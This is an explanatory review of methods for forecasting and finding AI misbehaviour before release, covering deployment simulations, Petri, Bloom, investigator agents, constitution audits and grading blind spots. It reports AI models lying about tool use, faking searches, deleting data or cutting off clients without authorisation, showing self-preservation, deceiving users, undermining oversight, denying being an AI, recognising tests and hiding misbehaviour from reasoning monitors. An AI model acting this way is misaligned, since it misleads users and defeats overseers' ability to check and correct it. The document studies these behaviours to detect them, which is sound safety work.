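The first row shows that the method can predict a large change, since lying about tools tripled and the forecast was almost exact. But the simulation also predicted that made-up facts would halve, and they became somewhat more common. The scoring rule gives common failures more weight, because the penalty for the same proportional error grows with the real rate. These two categories therefore dominated the total, and the simulation's advantage over the old rates on lying about tools nearly cancelled its disadvantage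 on made-up facts. Its error on calculator hacking then gave the old rates the better total, but the simulation would not have beaten them without that category either.

The paper's most quoted figure is a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates from the three releases. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that identifies the common ones will correlate well. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the old rates are used as the forecast.

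The team points out that the simulation is useful when rates change. Among the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight. Among the other nine, it was closer in only three. But nobody knows before the release which categories will change, and selecting the cases where the old rate turned out to be wrong guarantees that the old rate performs badly.

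A developer has to start from the forecast instead. Going by the published rates, the simulation predicted that eight categories would rise or fall from their old rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast was closer to the actual rate in four of these, and the old rate was closer in the other four. In this small sample, a developer who acted on a large predicted change would have done no better than chance.

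Part of the problem is that this comparison uses a simulated rate for the new model and a real rate for the old one, so any constant error in the simulation looks like a change. For harassment, the simulated rates were 36.5 for GPT-5.4 and 37.6 for GPT-5.2, which correctly suggests little change. The forecasts of direction compared two simulations in this way, which is probably the better way to use the method.

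### Where the largest error came from

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. Chance can't explain the error, because in 200,000 replies the real rate would produce about 70 cases and the forecast rate three or four.

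To find the cause, the team ran a further simulation that was possible only after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own users. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the simulated rate of GPT-5.4 on the conversations of GPT-5.2's users, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

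The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same simulator on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changed inputs. The second compares simulated and real deployments of the same model to the same users, so it measures how unrealistic the simulator is. The two errors can partly cancel if they have opposite effects on the estimate.

The simulator was the larger problem, especially for the worst forecasts. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulator must have made calculator hacking at least eight times too rare. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

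That is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can improve a simulator but can't make next month's users resemble last month's. The comparison covers only one change of model, though, and GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2. The inputs might shift much more after a release that lets people do something new. Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than they did between models. The team takes this as a reason to use the most recent conversations, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of the change.

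### How rare a failure the simulation can find

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. That figure isn't in the paper and presumably comes from the size of the simulations, since the samples from the earlier models held about 200,000 conversations each. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 messages, a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. A failure therefore needs to be several times more common than that for a simulation of this size to give a useful estimate of its rate.

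The paper does give a threshold for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour, and it is stricter, at about one in 35,000. It applies to the audit of some 700,000 real conversations after the release of GPT-5.4. The team assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. A new kind then has to be common enough to occur about 20 times on average:

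$$\frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{35{,}000}.$$

By the same standard, simulating 200,000 replies before the release could reliably find only failures that occur at least once in 10,000 replies.

There is little evidence for the assumption that the audit notices everything that occurs ten times. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The team knows of only one new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases, calculator hacking, and reports that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have caught it in advance. But calculator hacking was relatively common in GPT-5.1, and the team ran this check after learning about the behaviour.

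### Whether models recognise a replay

The team tested whether replays look like tests to a model by comparing GPT-5.2 in real use, in replays of its own conversations, and in ordinary tests. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other graders searched the reasoning traces for mentions of an alignment test and for metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight). The last two columns of the table cover a set of tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend) and SWE-Bench, a public set of programming tasks.

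| Measure | Real use | Replay | Scheming tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The replays look far more like real use than the tests do. The judges mostly relied on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", which real customers' messages seldom contain.

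Reasoning mentioned tests slightly less often in replays than in real use. A reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* offers a plausible reason. Models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and this happened less often in the simulator. If so, the lower rate reflects a difference between the replays and real use, and the replays could also miss misbehaviour, because unexpected tool errors often lead to it.

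The comparison also used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations that already contained its own replies. A candidate model has to continue replies written by its predecessor, and it might notice the difference if it can recognise its own style. These figures can't show whether it does, or rule out recognition that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

### Agents need simulated tools

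In a chat, the prefix holds nearly everything the model needs, but an agent also acts on files and accounts that have changed since the prefix was recorded. If the shop replayed an old complaint with the real refund tool, the customer might get a second refund, and an untested agent could do more serious harm. Removing the tools would prevent this, but the agent can't do its job without any.

OpenAI's researchers had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that the company's own staff had given to its programming agent Codex. GPT-5.5 took the place of GPT-5.4 for the last turn of each task, which can involve many tool calls, and the simulator made up what each call would have returned. It had four kinds of help:

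- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical answer, including an error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested realism by trying to tell the real ending of a task from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The misbehaviour rates also matched fairly well when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks.

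However, the judge was no more capable than the simulator, and the team had tuned both over eight rounds. A more capable judge may detect more differences. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. The model under test had also changed, so the drop may not be due to the judge alone. The original run is also less useful when the new agent takes a different route from the old one, and a new kind of failure may well begin that way.

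### From experiment to release decisions

OpenAI now uses the method for its releases, but consistently checking the forecasts against real rates after release has proved hard. The company published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but according to the report on GPT-5.6, it then changed its simulator so much that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how well a forecast predicts a model's behavior in real use.

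OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol with simulations of GPT-5.5, which cancels errors common to both. It predicted that the new model would produce about as much disallowed content as the old one on average, but 40% more in the sexual category. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would have appeared to change.

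The simulation of internal programming work gave a clearer warning, suggesting that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. This is perhaps the best evidence that the method works for agents, although some of the prefixes came from staff already using an early version of the model, which made the forecast easier.

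OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning traces. The graders for GPT-5.6 relied on those traces. If Astra's graders did too, part of the drop may be due to misbehaviour they couldn't see.

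A check after release can't correct for failures that the graders overlook, because it uses the same graders as the forecast. Those failures are missing from both numbers, so the forecast will look accurate.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Few organisations have the conversations that the method needs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll, who both work on Deployment Simulation at OpenAI, had five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new last reply for about 100,000 of the conversations. They then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with the rates in real use.

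Ninety-five percent of these forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is a wide margin, but the rates span four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts can separate common failures from rare ones. The correlation was 0.65. In the main paper's comparison, which covers three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

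GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the WildChat prompts about as often as it did in real use, which is more encouraging than those averages. The people who wrote the prompts in 2023 had never encountered the problem, but it still appeared because it came from the new model. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if people were already making the kind of request that provokes it.

The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to the use of tools, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. The typical forecast can't have been that much worse, since the six make up almost a third of all categories and 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. A few enormous misses may account for the figure. The weakness is understandable, since about two thirds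 of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting. Such a sample includes little agent work and few conversations as long as those in which the shop's agent goes wrong.

An outside group can run this kind of test on any model it can reach through an API, the interface programs use to access a model. Sheahan and Carroll did so with 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four companies, and got a ranking close to that of Petri, a tool that generates adversarial test conversations. Outsiders usually can't see the reasoning traces, though withholding these from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse. It is a bigger handicap that they need the developer's permission to test a model before release and can't compare their forecasts with the real rates, which only the developer knows. The shop has one advantage over them once its agent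 has been in use for a while, because it can replay its own customers' conversations with any new model it is considering.

All the published evidence about the method's accuracy comes from OpenAI, and no independent group seems to have repeated the main experiment. Another developer could do so with its own logs.

### What old conversations leave out

The main experiments covered only part of ChatGPT's use, leaving out people who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic. An agent like the shop's normally runs through the API, so the forecast rates are weak evidence of how it behaves. People who opt out or choose a temporary chat may also be more likely to discuss something sensitive.

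Regenerating a single reply doesn't show how a model's earlier replies would have changed the conversation. Suppose the shop's new agent concedes a little more each time a customer complains. If the old agent held firm for forty messages in the logs, the new one takes over a conversation in which the agent has conceded nothing. It might well refuse the refund too, although in real use it would have granted it long before. In preliminary experiments, the OpenAI team found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, so such effects may be small in ordinary chat. They could be larger for an agent that works for hours on its own.

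Past conversations can't show what people will do with an ability that models didn't have before. If the shop gives its next agent the power to change delivery addresses, thieves may try to redirect other people's parcels, and even a larger sample of old conversations would contain no such attempt. The team therefore warns against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

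Simulations are also likely to miss very rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The OpenAI team suggests sampling riskier conversations more often (a form of importance sampling), but this works only if some old conversation can provoke the failure. For other failures, the team recommends that developers keep using red teams and tests aimed at particular dangers.

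## Searching for inputs that make the model fail

Replaying old conversations can't reveal a failure that none of them triggers, so testers also search for inputs that trigger it. As in red teaming, finding one such input proves that the failure exists but reveals little about how common it is, because the tester chose inputs that seemed likely to cause it.

Importance sampling can still recover the real failure rate if the search draws from a known distribution. Suppose the shop makes half of its 1,000 test conversations longer than forty messages, while 3% of real ones are that long. The agent grants forbidden refunds in a fifth of the 500 long conversations, which gives 100 failures and a raw rate of 10%. Weighting each failure by 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 reduces the total to six in 1,000, which is the true rate of 0.6%.

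### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

The shop could do this only because it already suspected that long conversations were a problem. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to learn where to look for failures. They tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing, and counted a crash or a fall as a failure. The typical fully trained humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes (single trial runs). Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's whole training took.

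A program can't learn to predict failures from an agent that hardly ever fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed much more often. Their predictor takes a starting condition $x$, such as the shape of the track, and estimates the probability $f(x)$ that the agent will fail from there. They drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

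To estimate the failure rate, they needed a distribution that favours risky starting conditions without neglecting the rest. If $P(x)$ is the original distribution, $q(x)$ the one used for testing and $f_*(x)$ the true failure probability, the variance of a single weighted result is

$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f_*(x)}{q(x)} - p^2,$$

where $p$ is the overall failure rate. This is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$. Of two equally common conditions, one four times as risky as the other, the tester should therefore run the riskier one twice as often. In practice, the predictor's $f$ stands in for the unknown $f_*$, and a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise.

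| Median or typical number of episodes | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for the estimated failure rate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The median saving in finding a failure was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid, but the savings in estimating the rate were only about 14-fold and 34-fold. They were smaller because an estimate has to cover every risky condition, not just one. Including the time taken to train the predictor, the search for a fall was 61 times faster than random testing.

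The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found none, because training had fixed those particular cases and left others that could still make the agent fall.

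A generator supplied the tracks for the car, so the testers could draw thousands and rank them. Conversations with a language model have no such generator, and in current tools another language model usually writes them. To reweight such a conversation, a tester would have to know how likely real users are to produce it and how likely the search was to produce it. Nobody knows the first number, and the second is hard to calculate when the search adapts and retries. Most of these tools therefore produce examples, or rates that hold only for their own scenarios. (The forecasts of Jones and colleagues can help decide which model should write the queries.)

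### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool with three language models: an auditor, the target under test and a judge. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, an audit runs for up to 30 turns by default. It works like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed, a short description of a scenario and of what the auditor should try.
2. The auditor invents the details, writes the target's system prompt and sends the first message.
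3. The target answers or calls a tool. The auditor plays the user and makes up the tool's results.
4. The auditor continues, or rolls the conversation back to an earlier point and tries something else.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), citing the messages that justify each score.
6. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the seed.

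For the shop, a seed might describe two customers with the same name and a tool that can open either customer's file. Since the transcript includes tool calls, the judge could detect the agent opening the wrong file, which the shop's own record would not show.

Anthropic first ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models deceived users, undermined oversight or cooperated with misuse. Some, acting as agents in fictional companies, reported their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. When the researchers varied the scenario, models sometimes did this even if the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean. This suggests that the models were partly reacting to how the story was set up. A random sample of users' requests would be very unlikely to include such a case.

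The evidence for the judge mostly shows that its scores are consistent. When one judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misalignment than other judges did, and o4-mini underrated worrying transcripts in general. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and Anthropic recommends that people check a sample of the transcripts themselves.

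Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and repeated a warning that the scores depend on how many seeds could provoke a behaviour at all. That number is largely arbitrary, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. It also recommended trying draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This resembles the 2018 method, except that a person, rather than a predictor, learns from the weaker model.

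The third version of Petri came out in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic gave the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside its real software, with its own system prompt and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the average on their measure of how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models cheated on the tasks.

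### Bloom and the investigator agents

Petri explores many behaviours, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one that the researcher has already chosen. It has four stages. First, a model analyses a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts. The second stage writes scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, and the third runs them with the target model, simulating the user and the tools, until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main output is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

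Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, using three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination of model and behaviour. The differences between models were large. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 showed self-preservation in 10% of transcripts, compared with 85% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1.

One test of Bloom used models whose system prompts gave them one of ten odd habits, such as flattery. Bloom scored the altered model clearly higher than the original for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the original already did about as often. But this was an easy test, because Bloom got the same description of each habit that the altered model had in its prompt, and a tester looking for an unknown failure has no such description.

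Bloom's judge is better validated than Petri's. On 40 transcripts scored by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The choice of judge model matters a lot, since the correlation was only 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for o4-mini. The team had refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude models' mistakes, which probably gave Claude an advantage.

The elicitation rate applies to scenarios that a model wrote to provoke the behaviour, so it is not a general failure rate. It can also change substantially depending on which model plays out the scenarios. For example, one model was altered to become more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored about six points above the original when other models played out the scenarios, but only about one point above it when GPT-5 did.

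Both tools instruct a general-purpose model. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, instead trains models for the search and calls them investigator agents. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes an investigator that takes a target behaviour and produces varied prompts that bring it about. The investigator first learns to infer a prompt that could have produced a given answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for prompts that bring about the target behaviour, and in further rounds it searches for different ones. For hallucinations, a language model judged 25 attempts per target behaviour.

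Rare behaviours make this training difficult, because nearly every attempt fails and earns no reward. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, describes a way round this that uses a second model to supply examples of the behaviour. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the result is a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target's answers show the behaviour. A standard way to construct such a bound is

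$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim q}\big[\log M(o \mid x) - \log q(o)\big],$$

where $M(o \mid x)$ is the target's probability of giving answer $o$ to prompt $x$, and $q$ is a distribution that contains only answers showing the behaviour. The right-hand side rises as a prompt gets closer to working, even if the target has never yet shown the behaviour, so it can guide the search. A bound of this kind concerns the prompts that the investigator writes. It leaves open how often real users write anything similar.

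### Searching through a written specification

A tester can organise a search around a document that describes how the model should behave. One research team split Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 205 testable tenets and used Petri to search for violations of each. Claude Opus 4.5 was the auditor, and a Claude model reviewed every transcript the judge flagged.

| Target | Audits | Flagged | Confirmed | Violation rate |
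|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 15.0% |

The fall from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between four violations and nine could easily be due to chance. Google and OpenAI did not train their models to follow Anthropic's document, so their higher rates are not surprising. On a similar test of OpenAI's specification, GPT-5.2 had a slightly lower violation rate than Sonnet 4.6 (3.6% against 5.6%).

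Some of the failures were serious. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 was monitoring a computer network at night and mistook a routine backup for an attack. After three minutes without a reply from the staff, it cut off 2,400 clients. In four of its seven violations, the model denied being an AI because its instructions gave it a human name and role. Under the constitution, Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but it should also follow most instructions from the businesses that use it. These denials may be due to an unclear constitution as much as to poor training.

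The team usually ran only one audit per tenet to save money, so it would probably miss a violation that appears in only 10% of audits. A different search method, applied to the most important tenets, found violations that Petri had missed. Most often, Claude models had invented data, citations or calculations. Neither method could bring out some failures that Anthropic reported from its own tests, such as those that occurred when a model operated a computer through its screen. A search organised around a document also doesn't look for failures that the document doesn't mention.

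### When a search agrees with ordinary conversations

Petri's scenarios are extreme, while the WildChat collection consists mostly of short, everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll nevertheless found that models ranked almost identically on both. Across the eleven models that appeared in both comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs came out in the same order.

They suggest that ordinary conversations may carry a general signal of safety that also predicts behaviour in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's average may mostly reflect common minor faults, such as overconfidence or giving in too easily, and so be weak evidence about the rare disasters its seeds target. They don't know which is right. The constitution test shows how the second could happen, since one recurring fault made up more than half of Opus 4.6's violations. It is also possible that newer models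 do better on almost every measure, which would make two unrelated tests rank a mix of old and new models similarly.

The WildChat judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates. A better test would compare models of the same age, using only the most severe failures in each set. Until someone runs that test, the agreement is a weak reason to trust Petri's average on catastrophic behaviour.

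### False alarms

A search can find a real failure that is too rare to matter. Suppose it finds a conversation that makes the shop's agent refund 50 too much, but only one customer in ten million would write something similar. At a million conversations a day, the shop would lose about 50 every ten days. Rarity is less reassuring when the failure is worth exploiting, because a thief can also search for conversations that trigger it and reuse them.

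Repeated attempts also make rare behaviour look common. If each continuation of a conversation has a 2% chance of leading to a failure, an auditor that can roll back and try 30 continuations will find at least one failure about 45% of the time. A tester can check for this by rerunning the conversation that produced the failure many times, unchanged, and measuring how often the failure recurs.

Some results of these searches are not failures. In the constitution test, the reviewing model confirmed only 129 of the 310 flagged transcripts (42%). Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions, which turned tests of a model's own initiative into tests of whether it follows instructions. One example in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* has a similar weakness. The prompt asks for a text about someone who can't let go of possessions, and the target writes about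 a box of old receipts. This shows that the target can write such a text on request, but it isn't evidence about the target's own tendencies.

### Misses and familiar scenarios

A search misses failures that occur only on inputs it can't produce. Petri and Bloom can both invent a tool's results, so a fault that depends on how a shop's real payment system responds may never appear. The auditor also has to be capable enough to simulate the situation, and Anthropic says Petri may struggle with complicated software or large calculations.

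An agent searching for failures can also get stuck on its first idea. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found a model's deliberately trained hidden goal in only 13% of runs, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Just four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Since the pool had more than four agents, they probably shared some blind spots, or correct answers were lost in the pooling.

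Model-written scenarios tend to resemble each other, so a thousand from one model may be much less varied than a thousand real conversations. In the first version of Petri, the simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people in a large collection of chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying one that a person has written. Using several auditors and seeds from people with different experience helps, but Bloom's results show that each model has its own slant. When asked for political questions, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the other models did, while GPT-5's were largely neutral.

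Attempts to make scenarios more realistic can also cause tests to miss failures. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, which together cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers found a likely reason in the transcripts: the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among more routine material, and some models never noticed them. A lower score in such a test is therefore not evidence of better behaviour.

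### What a failed search shows

A clean random sample puts an upper bound on the failure rate. A search that finds nothing gives no such bound, and its value depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that a failure of the kind in question exists, and $s$ the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the failure exists is

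$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}.$$

If $\pi$ is 50% and $s$ is 13%, as for the single agent looking for a hidden goal, a failed search lowers the probability only to 47%. If $s$ is 42%, as for the pooled agents, the probability falls to 37%. A search that finds nine in ten such failures would lower it to 9%. If the trigger is rare and follows no pattern, $s$ stays close to zero no matter how cleverly the tester chooses the questions.

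Testers can estimate $s$ by planting failures and counting how many the search finds. *AuditBench* (2026) did this with models trained to have hidden behaviours, and ran its investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The investigator's success varied greatly with how the behaviours were trained in. An estimate from one kind of planted failure may therefore be far too high for another kind, or for failures that arise naturally.

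As a crude check on its search, the shop could secretly instruct a copy of its agent to grant forbidden refunds after forty messages, then run the same search on the copy. If the search misses this planted fault, finding no faults in the real agent is very weak evidence that it has none.

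## Failures lost in the record and in the score

A search may well make the shop's agent fail, but the shop can still overlook the failure because its staff keep only the agent's last message. That message can read "refund issued" after very different runs.

| What happened | Last message | Tool calls | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper refund | "Refund issued" | Opens the customer's file, requests the refund | Refund |
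| The agent never requested the refund | "Refund issued" | Opens the customer's file | No refund |
| The payment system rejected the request | "Refund issued" | Opens the customer's file, requests the refund | No refund |
| Refund after a look at a stranger's file | "Refund issued" | Opens a stranger's file, opens the customer's file, requests the refund | Refund |

The ledger shows both missing refunds but not the opened file. The list of tool calls shows the opened file, but without the tools' replies it can't show that the payment system rejected a request. The shop needs both records to tell all four runs apart.

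A better grader can't recover what was never recorded. If all 3,000 test runs end with the same two words and only those words are recorded, the grader can either pass every run and miss the 60 or so in which the model opened a file, or fail every run and raise about 2,940 false alarms.

### Right answers from runs that went wrong

*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how much a final answer leaves out when agents answer questions about sensors in buildings. A program generates each task from real sensor logs. A simulated operator asks for a reading, often without giving the time or place, so that the agent has to ask. The operator then changes the request, asks whether the data are good enough to report, and asks which sensor the answer came from. The program works out the correct sensor, time and value for every step from the logs. A run passes only if it meets every requirement.

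Three models each attempted 130 test tasks three times. Of the 1,111 runs that received a verdict, 216 failed. In 123 of those (56.9%), the final answer passed its own check. A benchmark that graded only final answers would have found 93 failures, a rate of 8.4% instead of 19.4%. Only 14 of the 216 failed runs (6.5%) had a final answer that accounted for everything that had gone wrong.

In one failed run, the operator asked which sensor ranked first in March, changed the month to February, and then asked about the quality of the top sensor's data. The agent checked the data from March's top sensor, but its final answer still passed. Kim and Lee looked for this mistake in 81 runs on ranking tasks. The agent had checked the right sensor in all 41 runs that passed and the wrong one in 28 of the 40 that failed.

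Final answers probably passed so often because they were easy to get right. In every task, the agent must decide whether to report the result, withhold it or ask for more detail, and it can decide correctly even when it has looked at the wrong sensor. A benchmark with a harder final question would hide fewer failures.

The 6.5% is less informative than it looks. Kim and Lee counted a failure as visible in the final answer only if it was a failure of the answer's own check or of the last step, so they counted any earlier mistake as hidden by definition. It is also unclear how many of the 216 failures would matter to a real operator. Two reviewers read a sample that included 31 failed runs, and both found the agent's answers acceptable in 30 of them. Perhaps the runs looked better than they were, or some requirements were too strict. The reviewers couldn't settle this, because when they judged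 whether runs had met all the requirements, one left 85 of 87 undecided and the other accepted 86.

A score can also miss failures when it depends on more than the final message. Kim and Lee wrote pairs of runs for τ³ Airline, another benchmark of simulated airline service, and scored them with its official scorer. In one pair, the agent refused a cancellation that the policy forbids in one run and agreed to it in the other. In another pair, it verified a customer's membership in one run and skipped the check in the other. Every run got full marks because the two versions did not differ in anything the scorer uses. By their count, the main score directly covered only 20 of the 112 requirements in the benchmark's tasks. The pairs show that such failures can pass, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens because no model produced the runs.

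### Tool calls that never reached the record

The record can even be empty when the model tried to call a tool. A language model only writes text, so developers use a template to put a description of the tools and the format for calling them into the prompt. The model then writes a call, and a program called a parser finds it and passes it on for execution. If the model uses a format that the parser doesn't recognise, the server may report no error and no tool call, as it would if the model had not tried to call a tool.

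Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, show how large the effect can be. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on simple calls and longer tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. With the setup documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family, the model scored 0.00 on both. With a template and parser made for this model, the same weights scored 0.96 on the simple calls and 0.19 on the longer tasks.

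To find out which component was at fault, they tested all four combinations of the original and replacement templates and parsers on 200 requests. Replacing both components recovered calls from 196 requests, while replacing only one or neither recovered none. Each component worked as designed, but the two had to match each other and the model.

A new template changes what the model reads, so the higher scores alone don't prove that the original outputs contained correct calls. Wang and Sang therefore used a separate program to extract the calls from the 100 stored outputs for the simple tasks. Of these, 97 were well formed and 92 passed the benchmark's official check. Although the model had scored zero, it had answered at least 92 of the 100 tasks correctly.

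A mismatched parser makes a model look worse than it is on a benchmark of ability, but it can make the model look better in a safety test. If the shop tested its agent with such a parser, none of the forbidden refunds the agent tried to issue would go through. The shop would first see forbidden refunds after launch, once somebody had fixed the parser so that the agent could do its job.

The mismatch can also hide differences between models. Under the family's documented setup, the server reported no calls from any of five Qwen2.5-Coder models. But the share of outputs that appeared to contain a call rose with model size: 0%, 4%, 21%, 36% and 80%. The program that counted these outputs was right in 36 of the 40 cases people checked, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the increase is far too large for errors at that rate to explain.

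Wang and Sang trained the 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems with a tool that runs tests on its code. They did two training runs that differed only in the parser. The model's tool calls led to 10 executions in the first run and 16,844 in the second.

The first run contained about 8,700 outputs that looked like calls, so the first parser did not hide almost 17,000 calls. In the second run, the model received the test results and continued the conversation, which gave it more chances to call the tool.

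The extra practice brought no detectable gain. On 542 new problems, the model trained with the working parser solved 427 and the other solved 430. In a later comparison, in which the models could call the tool themselves, each solved 248. Each parser was used in only one training run, and the second comparison is compatible with a difference of about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a small benefit remains possible.

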